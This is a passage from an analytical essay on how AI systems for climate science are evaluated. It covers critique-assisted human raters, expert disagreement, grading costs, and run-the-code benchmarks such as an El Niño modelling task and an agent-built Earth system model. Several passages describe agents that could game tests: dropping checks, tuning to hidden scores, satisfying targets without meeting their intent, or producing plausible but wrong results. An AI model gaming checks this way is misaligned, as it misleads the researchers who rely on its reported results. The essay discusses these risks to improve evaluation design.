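The benefit of the critiques is uncertain, because a rise from 53 catches to 64 on only 30 answers could be partly or wholly due to chance. Other results in the study suggest that critiques do make raters notice more. Raters with critiques reported the most faults in GPT-4's answers, and raters who had never seen one reported the fewest. Raters who had used critiques in earlier work but had none this time were in between, so they may have learned what to look for. If so, a week of assisted grading could be useful training for non-specialists. However, some of the additional faults that raters reported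 may not be real.

### When the help is wrong

Bulian and colleagues warn that a critique can convince raters that an answer has a fault when it doesn't. Every answer in their planted-fault test had a real fault, so the test doesn't measure this risk.

Some of the critiques reproduced in their paper were irrelevant. One question was how more carbon dioxide affects the minerals in crops. The answer was that mineral levels can fall even though the plants may grow larger. GPT-4's critique was that the answer ignored uncertainty about possible benefits, such as higher yields and more farmland as frozen ground thaws. The question wasn't about either, but the raters gave the answer an average of 1.6 out of 5 for uncertainty, perhaps for better reasons of their own.

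Another question was how much cows contribute to climate change. According to the answer, which cited the US Environmental Protection Agency, cattle and other livestock cause about 5.5% of all human greenhouse gas emissions. The critique faulted the answer for leaving out ways to reduce these emissions but missed a more serious problem. The 5.5% looks like a figure for the United States, and the usual global estimates are more than twice as high. A rater who relied on this critique would have marked the answer down for the wrong reason and overlooked the doubtful number.

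The prompt may have encouraged such quibbles, because it instructed GPT-4 to express disagreement unless it fully agreed that the answer met the criterion. When GPT-4 rated the completeness of its own answers, the critiques lowered its average mark from 4.59 to 2.97.

Human raters who found a critique unhelpful tended to give the answer higher marks. Bulian and colleagues take this as a sign that raters thought critically and didn't follow the critiques blindly. It shows that raters sometimes rejected a critique, but not that they rejected the right ones, because someone who likes an answer is likely to find criticism of it unhelpful even when it is fair.

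Outside climate science, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured how a model's suggestions affected people's accuracy on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Seeing the suggestions raised accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right and by 5 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain could be due to chance. The study calls this pattern overreliance, although people did no worse on average with wrong suggestions than with none.

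The form of the help seems to matter. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) concluded that raters relied too heavily on a model's verdict when it came with evidence and reasoning, or with the model's stated confidence. Showing two contrasting verdicts seemed to reduce the problem. Similarly, one of the two experiments in *Confirmation bias* found that arguments for both possible answers helped people when the model was wrong. The climate critiques argued only one side, usually supported by a quotation from Wikipedia. A second critique defending the answer would be easy to add.

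Neither experiment in *Confirmation bias* found an overall advantage for the simple kinds of help it tested. Its reanalysis of earlier, more encouraging work suggests that people probably succeeded in that work partly because they knew things the models didn't. Raters with climate degrees may have known things GPT-4 didn't in 2023, but few non-specialists would have that advantage over the models of late 2026.

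Giving all graders the same help can also make them agree for the wrong reason. In a very small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper based on the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely only because they had all read the same list of problems. If the critique missed a problem, combining their ratings wouldn't reveal it.

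Even experts can miss many errors in an AI's grades. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked the grades an AI system had given to teaching videos. Some of the grades contained planted errors. The experts caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct grades. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of those that were off by four points. If each expert caught errors independently, a majority vote of three would catch 41%, slightly fewer than one expert alone. However, the experts rarely changed their own ratings after seeing the AI's, so the errors they missed usually didn't affect those ratings.

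### Experts and lay graders in other fields

None of the climate studies had laypeople and specialists grade the same answers. The closest substitute comes from health. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues had ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists choose between pairs of model answers in their own fields. The dietitians agreed with an automated judge 68% of the time, the psychologists 64% and lay users 80%. Choosing at random would give 50% agreement.

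The judge therefore agreed more with ordinary users than with specialists. Checking an automated judge against whoever is available can be misleading, because a check against laypeople would have made this one look reliable. The specialists were not necessarily right whenever they disagreed with the judge, and the exact percentages are uncertain because each field had only 25 questions. The judge was also a model from 2024 or earlier and had no expert rubric.

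*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), a study of drug advice, separates choosing the better answer from finding the errors. It used 70 real questions sent to a German hospital's drug information centre, almost all by doctors. Three doctors compared the centre's replies with ChatGPT's (GPT-3.5) without knowing which was which. One had a year of professional experience, one had four years, and one was a specialist in clinical pharmacology with 23 years.

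The doctors agreed almost perfectly on which reply was better (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.943), but much less on which replies contained factual errors (0.486). The least experienced doctor found errors in 46% of ChatGPT's replies, the next least experienced in 33%, and the specialist in 56%.

With only one person at each level, these differences may reflect the individuals rather than their experience, and the doctor with one year's experience found more errors than the one with four. The contrast between the two tasks is more useful. When one answer is much better than the other, a beginner can pick it as reliably as a specialist can. This was the case with ChatGPT in 2023, when the beginner's median rating was 5 out of 5 for the centre's replies and 2 for ChatGPT's. As models improve and the answers become closer in quality, graders have to rely more on finding specific errors, and even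 these doctors disagreed on that task.

It's less clear whether deep expertise in the exact topic adds much to general training in the field. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* had five experts compare AI-written reports on computer science. An automated judge agreed with their preferences 65% of the time on questions chosen from their general area, but 57% of the time on questions they wrote about their own research. The study concludes that the judge's preferences match a general researcher's better than a specialist's.

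This fits the results from dietitians and psychologists, but the evidence is weak. The two figures come from only 60 and 75 comparisons, so the eight-point gap between them could easily be due to chance. On one of the four criteria, whether each passage was relevant, the judge agreed more with the deeper experts (55% versus 43%).

### What experts cost and how often they disagree

The experts in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* earned an average of $31 an hour and took 45 to 50 minutes to rank three reports. When they also scored each criterion, the task took 90 minutes. Ranking three reports gives three pairwise comparisons, so each comparison took about 16 minutes and cost about $8.

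At that rate, going once through the 4,147 comparisons that CLINB's judge made would take about 1,100 hours and cost roughly $34,000. CLINB's answers are shorter than those reports, which would reduce the time, but senior climate scientists would normally cost more than $31 an hour. A large AI company could easily afford this, but it would be harder for the six senior academics to find more than 180 hours each.

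Bulian and colleagues found that raters spent less time on high marks than on low ones. This was partly because raters had to say what was wrong when they gave a low mark, but higher marks were quicker even among those that required no explanation. A form that asks for a reason only when the mark is low gives tired graders an incentive to mark generously. Asking for a reason for every mark would remove that incentive.

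Experts disagree even when they take the time to judge carefully. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports only 55% of the time. Much of this disagreement arose because the study counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other chose a winner. With half credit for such cases, agreement was 83%. Experts also agreed more often when the reports differed more in quality.

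The rest of the disagreement came largely from different priorities. One expert's preferences followed citations and relevance most closely, while another's followed relevance and coverage. CLINB's researchers and senior scientists also seem to have prioritized images differently. Instructions that state how much each criterion counts could resolve such disagreements, but more knowledge doesn't.

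For the same reason, an expert's verdict is not automatically right. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) collected 1,050 ratings from each of three specialists, who mostly agreed but had reasonable disagreements. It used the median of their ratings as a reference for comparison and argued against treating expert ratings as the truth.

How much the climate raters agreed depended on what they were marking. For GPT-4's answers, alpha was 0.71 for linguistic correctness, 0.46 for completeness and 0.32 for specificity. Bulian and colleagues advise against using their panels of three to grade individual answers, though they consider the averages good enough to compare models. A user checking whether one answer is sound therefore needs a better grader than a developer does when comparing the average quality of two models.

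*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of how researchers measure agreement, notes that specialised subjects often require experts, but that experts with similar backgrounds can agree because they share a bias. For example, six specialists in physical climate science might all pass a weak paragraph on insurance or crop prices, which is a good reason to have an expert in climate finance among CLINB's senior academics.

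## Research tasks checked by running the work

When a language model produces a program or a small climate model, graders can run it and test how it behaves. As with textbook problems, good prose can't raise the score. But the test covers a whole analysis or simulation instead of a single number, and some tasks address questions that nobody has settled. The science edition of Terminal-Bench, for example, has 70 tasks from several fields, including Earth science, each with its own reproducible test.

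Experts still have to choose the tests, and their choice can decide which model comes out ahead.

### Programs that run but give wrong numbers

It is easy to check that a program finishes without an error, but its results may still be wrong. In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026) gave six language models seven tasks analysing output from a US Earth system model, such as comparing simulated river flow with gauge readings. Each language model attempted each task four times, producing 168 programs in all. Only 9 programs matched a reference that the researchers had made and checked by hand. Another 111 crashed, and 21 gave results that any specialist would reject, such as identical rainfall in the Amazon and Orange river basins. The other 27 produced plausible figures with wrong numbers, which the researchers call silent failures.

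In one silent failure, GPT-5 drew a polished map and bar charts of the water balance in six river basins, but its program had counted coastal grid cells in full even when they were partly sea. The basin averages were still within 1% to 2% of the reference. An error this small may not matter for many purposes, but a specialist could not have seen it in the figure, and it would have fallen within AtmosSci-Bench's 5% tolerance.

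Zhou and colleagues then sent the error message from each crash back to the model that wrote the program, for up to three rounds of repairs. After the repairs, 61 of the crashed programs ran, but only 6 gave the right results. Another 39 became silent failures, raising the number of silent failures from 27 to 66. An error message helps a model fix a missing file or a mismatched table, but no message appears when a program uses the wrong units.

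Comparing several models' answers wouldn't have caught all of these mistakes, because different models often made the same one. On one task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow over each month before looking for extremes, which smooths out floods.

The models did much better when they could only combine tools that specialists had already written and checked, with 137 of 168 runs matching the reference and 8 silent failures. The comparison probably favours the tools somewhat, because a match had to be exact to the last digit and the reference was a workflow, probably built from the same tools. But the researchers traced 24 of the original 27 silent failures to units, averaging or the choice of method, so rounding is not the main explanation.

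### Building a model of El Niño

El Niño is a warming of the central and eastern tropical Pacific that returns irregularly, every two to seven years, and changes weather around the world. Together with its cold counterpart, La Niña, it forms the El Niño–Southern Oscillation (ENSO), the largest year-to-year variation in the climate.

Scientists still disagree about what makes El Niño events differ so much in strength, duration and location, so no answer key exists for a model of it. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SCIEXAM FOR ENSO*, had AI agents build such models anyway and tested how the models behaved. Each model had to describe five quantities: the surface temperature of the central and eastern Pacific, the depth of the warm water layer in the west, the current in the central Pacific, and the wind in the west. The general form was

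dX = f(X, t) dt + Σ(X, t) dW

Here X stands for the five quantities, and f is the predictable part of their change over a short time. The random disturbances dW represent everything the model leaves out, and Σ sets their size. The agents had to choose f and Σ. They received observations from 1980 to 2014 and a 1997 paper with the basic theory, and had six hours for three stages of work.

First, the agents turned the raw observations into monthly values. They could not continue until these matched a correctly processed version, so an unnoticed data error couldn't spoil later steps. They then had up to 90 minutes to write diagnostics, which are programs that compare a model with the observations. The instructions described what the graders would look for but gave no formulas, weights or thresholds. Finally, the agents built their models, using the diagnostics as their only feedback.

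The agents could run their diagnostics during this last stage but not change them. Otherwise, an agent whose model produced too few strong events could have dropped the check for strong events. Zhang and colleagues also hid the official scores until the end, because an agent that saw them could have tuned its model to the scoring formula.

### The hidden tests

The hidden tests cover statistics, reconstruction and forecasts. For statistics, the graders run the model for 2,300 years, discard the first 200, and compare the rest with observations from 1950 to 2019. They look at five features:

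- the distribution of temperatures
- the time of year when they vary most
- how long warm and cold spells last
- how often seven types of event occur
- whether strong events peak further east

The statistics score is halfway between the mean of the five marks and the lowest mark. A model with 0.9 on four features and 0.2 on the fifth has a mean of 0.76 but a score of 0.48, so four successes can't make up for one serious failure.

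A model can have realistic statistics even if its quantities affect each other in the wrong way. In the reconstruction test, the graders therefore give the model the two observed temperature records and use it to infer the water depth, current and wind. They then give it the observed records of those three quantities and use it to infer the two temperatures. The score is the share of the variation in the hidden records that the model explains.

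The forecasting test uses data from 2015 to 2024, which the agents never received. The model forecasts both temperatures up to 12 months ahead, and the graders compare its errors with those of persistence, a forecast that conditions will stay as they are now. A score of 0.3 means the model's errors are roughly 30% smaller than persistence's.

Persistence is easy to beat at long range. If today's temperature has a correlation of ρ with the temperature some months later, and temperatures typically differ from normal by σ, the typical error of persistence is

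σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

For El Niño, ρ falls to about zero after roughly a year, which makes the error 1.41σ. Forecasting normal conditions would give an error of σ, which is 29% smaller. At the longest range, a model therefore earns credit just for letting warm and cold spells fade, which a tougher baseline would also do.

The overall score is 0.3 for statistics, 0.3 for reconstruction and 0.4 for forecasts, each multiplied by the model's result.

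### Six agent systems above a published model

For comparison, the graders ran the same tests on a five-variable model that scientists published in 2024. Yinling Zhang led the work on both that model and the benchmark.

| System | Statistics | Reconstruction | Forecasts | Overall | Best saved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.715 | 0.639 | 0.274 | 0.515 | 0.531 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.620 | 0.570 | 0.305 | 0.479 | 0.500 |
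| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.554 | 0.515 | 0.306 | 0.443 | 0.466 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.530 | 0.629 | 0.237 | 0.442 | 0.475 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.548 | 0.589 | 0.247 | 0.440 | 0.508 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.412 | 0.595 | 0.252 | 0.403 | 0.404 |
| Published model | 0.727 | 0.323 | 0.157 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.406 | 0.503 | 0.241 | 0.369 | 0.394 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.418 | 0.508 | 0.183 | 0.351 | 0.452 |
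| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.285 | 0.530 | 0.251 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.238 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.222 | 0.261 | 0.108 | 0.188 | 0.228 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.118 | 0.062 | 0.000 | 0.054 | 0.120 |

In six hours of unsupervised work, six of the twelve agent systems built models that scored higher overall than the published one. Kimi K3's run cost about $44. The published model was still the best at statistics, but most of the agents' models were clearly better at reconstruction and forecasting.

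The result depends only slightly on the weights. With equal weights, the same six systems beat the published model, and five do if the statistics test has a weight of 0.4. Zhang and colleagues took the statistics and reconstruction tests from the 2024 study's criteria and added the forecasting test for the benchmark. Without the forecasting test and with equal weights for the other two, five systems would beat the published model.

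It is harder to say whether the comparison was fair, because each side had an advantage. The published model's developers had observations from all the test periods, while the agents had only 35 years of data. But the agents knew that forecasts would count, and nobody had tuned the published model to this combination of tests.

Each system ran only once, so another run could change the order. The agents also didn't always finish with their best model. Claude Opus 5 had a version that scored 0.508 but ended with one that scored 0.440. Its diagnostics may have been a poor guide to the hidden scores, or it may have left the weaker version in place because the instructions said the best saved version would count. The main ranking uses the final versions. With their best versions, eight systems would have beaten the published model.

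### Did the agents remember El Niño's history?

Records of past El Niño events are easy to find, and the models had probably seen many of them in training. Zhang and colleagues argue that this would help little, because a model with a few dozen coefficients can't store the record. They also ran Claude Fable 5.1 again under three changed conditions:

| Condition | Final score | Best saved version |
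|---|---|---|
| Original run, offline | 0.515 | 0.531 |
| Offline, calendar years hidden | 0.463 | 0.482 |
| Web access to research papers and data | 0.386 | 0.475 |
| Web access to research papers only | 0.406 | 0.528 |

With the years hidden, Fable 5.1 still scored much higher than the published model's 0.378. The drop from 0.515 could mean that it had made some use of remembered dates, or it could be ordinary variation between runs. One run isn't enough to tell which. Even without the years, a model might recognise the very strong events of 1982–83 and 1997–98 from their size and spacing. The test also can't detect whether the agent remembered equations from published El Niño models, which would be more useful than dates.

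Access to more information didn't raise the score. When Fable 5.1 could download data, it tuned its model to a list of events from an operational El Niño index instead of the observations it had received. When it could read only papers, it built a simpler model whose connections followed established theory. The best version of this model did better on statistics than the original run's best, but worse on reconstruction. In both web conditions, the researchers blocked the paper that describes the published model.

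### Similar scores from different physics

In the eastern Pacific, warm events tend to be stronger than cold ones, and scientists have two main explanations. One is that the ocean and atmosphere respond disproportionately to warming, for example through the winds. The other is that random disturbances become larger when the water is warm, which can produce the same pattern even if everything else responds in proportion.

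The task mentioned neither explanation. Zhang and colleagues took the nine models that beat or came close to the published one and removed parts that contributed little to the scores. Four of the simplified models relied on larger disturbances in warm conditions and five on a disproportionate response. GPT-5.5's model worked almost equally well either way, with scores of 0.398 and 0.395, so the tests couldn't show which explanation it needed. This fairly reflects the scientific debate, but it also means a high score doesn't establish that a model relies on the right explanation.

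In three of the nine models, the researchers could remove both mechanisms and keep at least 95% of the overall score. Without the mechanisms, warm and cold events were almost equally strong, which a climate scientist would consider a serious defect. Because the score barely fell, the researchers had to compare the simulated distribution of temperatures with the observed one to reject these versions.

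### Formulas for rain

Rain forms in warm clouds when droplets collide and merge. Climate models can't simulate individual droplets, so they use formulas, called parameterizations, to estimate how quickly cloud water turns into rain. In *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?*, Lamb (2026) tested whether language models could write better formulas. Instruments can't follow these collisions inside a real cloud, so she checked the formulas against detailed droplet simulations. The simulations cover 819 combinations of water content, droplet size and spread of sizes, and she reserved 100 of these for the final test.

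Lamb first had ten language models translate each of four published formulas into code ten times, without supervision. The code had to run, conserve water, stay stable for six simulated hours and allow automatic tuning. Between 74 and 99 of the 100 attempts at each formula passed all the checks.

For the formula with the lowest pass rate, Lamb had supplied Parts I and II of a series of papers, but the equations are in Part IV. So 74 programs passed even though the models had not received the equations they were supposed to translate. Some models may have remembered the equations from training, but a program can also conserve water and stay stable with the wrong formula, so a pass doesn't show that it uses the right one.

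The models then wrote their own formulas. Each made ten single attempts, and ten more in which it revised its formula over four rounds of feedback from the simulations. Feedback lowered the median error for eight of the ten models, but the improvement was statistically significant for only one. Part of the benefit may come from having more tries, because for half of the models, the best of four separate attempts was at least as good as a typical formula refined with feedback. Twelve rounds of feedback helped both models that Lamb tested this way, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

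Of the 100 formulas refined over four rounds, 19 did better than the most accurate published formula. But that formula's coefficients had been fitted to different reference calculations. When Lamb retuned them to her simulations, only two formulas still did better, both from Claude Opus 5.5. The El Niño study compares its agents only with a published model that nobody had retuned, so retuning it might shrink their lead too.

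| | Published formula | Retuned | Best agent formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the amount of rain (relative) | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Average percentage error in the amount of rain | 191% | 47% | 48% |
| Error in when rain starts to form | 7.7 min | 6.0 min | 5.5 min |

Which formula is better depends on the error measure. The agent's formula is slightly better on relative error, which gives more weight to times when there is a lot of rain, while the retuned formula is slightly better on percentage error, which counts every moment equally, including the start, when there is hardly any rain. Someone who knows what the climate model is for has to decide which measure matters more. The agent's formula is also the best of 100 on the test cases, so its small lead may be partly luck.

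The winning formula is a modified version of the published one. Lamb says it isn't yet clear whether agents can improve the physics or mainly recombine existing ideas. She also spent about 22 hours and 131 prompts guiding Claude Opus 4.8 through a more original design, a neural network with built-in physical rules. The network was less accurate than several older methods. Translating the four published formulas with her guidance took five prompts and about half an hour.

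### Checking an agent-built Earth system model

A formula that works in isolation can still cause problems inside a full climate model, where other processes may amplify small errors. Gentine, Balwada and colleagues (2026), including Lamb, faced this problem on a much larger scale in *legoESM*. They used agents to write most of an Earth system model, with an atmosphere, ocean, land surface and sea ice. After nine months, the model had about 620,000 lines of model code and 824,000 lines of tests.

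The agents wrote good code quickly but sometimes made things up in ways that were hard to notice. The team therefore checked the code in increasingly demanding steps:

- **Code review:** a model from a different company looked for faults in every substantial change. Claude wrote most of the code, and OpenAI's Codex reviewed it.
- **Unit tests:** agents wrote small programs that each checked one piece of code.
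- **Known physical limits:** the team ran single processes in simple cases that have an exact solution. For example, viscosity should damp a wave four times as fast if the wave is half as long.
- **Full simulations:** the team compared the results with established models and, for some components, with observations.

Some errors did not show up in the usual error statistics. One version of the atmosphere model divides the globe into six panels, like the faces of an inflated cube, and faint false patterns appeared along the panel edges. They were visible only on maps of the north–south wind, so the team added image comparisons to its tests.

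The agents' ocean code matched NEMO, an established European ocean model, to three or four digits almost everywhere. But a few cells next to underwater slopes could have errors as large as the correct values, and these cells help control the strength of the current around Antarctica. To find such errors, the team added up each term of the equations over important regions and compared the totals with NEMO's. This also revealed that the agents had left out freshwater runoff from land. An average over the whole ocean would have hidden the problem, so designing a useful test required knowing where small errors have large effects.

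The corrected ocean is close to NEMO. Between 60° south and 60° north, their average surface temperatures at each latitude differ by at most about 0.3°C, though the difference reaches about 0.9°C near Antarctica. The agents can therefore reproduce an established model, including any errors it has.

The scientists decided which model each component should match, which formulas to include, and when to replace a simple formula with a more complex one. Without supervision, the agents tended to add unneeded features and stray from the goal. Gentine and colleagues note that good benchmarks are scarce for the land surface, sea ice and the fully coupled system. For the land surface, where many biological processes have no exact equations, the team relied more on conservation checks and on tower measurements of heat and water exchange with the air. They argue that as code becomes easier to write,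 tests and reference data increasingly contain the field's knowledge.

### Research tasks that experts still grade

Experts, rather than tests of this kind, graded EarthLink, an agent that plans climate analyses, writes the code and draws the figures. In *EarthLink*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave it 36 tasks, 23 of them fairly simple, such as mapping average temperatures. The experts marked the plan, the code and the figure from 1 to 5, and 16 tasks averaged at least 4. EarthLink was best at planning and worst at figures.

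The three marks are useful because they show where the agent fails. But a third of the score depends on the figure, so a correct analysis with a badly labelled figure could score below 4. The meaning of a 4 is also unclear, because Guo and colleagues compare it to a junior researcher's work in one place and call scores above 4 "expert-level" in another.

A human grader can generously credit an answer that a numerical test would mark down. When the researchers asked EarthLink to estimate climate sensitivity without the standard statistical method, it used a simple shortcut that gave a less accurate answer, and they took the attempt as a sign of humanlike physical intuition. The approach may have been sensible, but a test against a known value would have recorded only the larger error. But experts can also grade work that has no known value to test against, such as EarthLink's projections of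 city temperatures for 2041 to 2060. Guo and colleagues warn that the agent can produce "plausibly wrong" results, and say that experts must remain the final judges.

ClimaBench, the benchmark that Wang and colleagues built for their research agent ClimAgent, depends even more on judgement. A language model read 1,000 publications and official reports and extracted the main steps of each solution. The agents ran code to produce their final reports, but the score comes from GPT-4o, which graded the reports on their analysis, rigour, practicality and scientific validity, and treatment of results and bias.

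Some of GPT-4o's marks as a grader are hard to reconcile. On problems from 2000 to 2024, GPT-4o without an agent system scored 3.92 for rigour but 8.42 for practicality and scientific validity. A solution with poorly justified assumptions and methods can hardly be that scientifically sound. GPT-4o may have given high marks to reports that sounded practical, and here it was also grading its own work.

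Five senior PhD students in climate science and related fields also graded 100 of ClimAgent's solutions. Their average overall mark was 8.94, compared with 8.89 from the automated judge, and Wang and colleagues conclude that the automated grading is sound. But the averages can match even if the marks differ on every solution. If the students gave half the solutions a 10 and the rest an 8, and the judge did the opposite, both would average 9. The correlation between their marks on individual solutions would be much better evidence. The benchmark's size is also uncertain, because the paper gives it as 220 tasks in one place and 320 in another.

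### What these tests leave out

Observations can test a model only in conditions that have already occurred. Gentine and colleagues compared ten formulas for storm clouds with detailed simulations at sea-surface temperatures of about 22, 27 and 32°C. Even after tuning, three formulas became much less accurate as the water warmed, while another improved. A formula that passes every test in today's tropics may therefore fail in the warmer climate scientists want to project.

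Agents can also learn to satisfy a test without doing what its designers wanted. On the hardest problems, the legoESM team ran agents in a loop until they met a target. This works well if the target covers everything that matters, but the false patterns at the panel edges would have passed a target based on the usual error statistics. SciExam's hidden scores protect against this for now, but Zhang and colleagues have published the graders along with the code, so developers could tune later agents to them, deliberately or not. New observations offer some protection, because no agent can have trained on next year's El Niño. But each year adds only 12 months of data, so building a new test this way would take a long time.

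Much expert work has no result that a program can test. Running code can't settle how much weight to give conflicting studies of the Atlantic overturning circulation, or whether to assign a finding medium or high confidence. Even the El Niño task includes some work of this kind. Each agent had to describe in writing its model's equations and the physical mechanisms behind them, but the graders scored only the model's behaviour, so a wrong explanation would not have lowered the agent's score.
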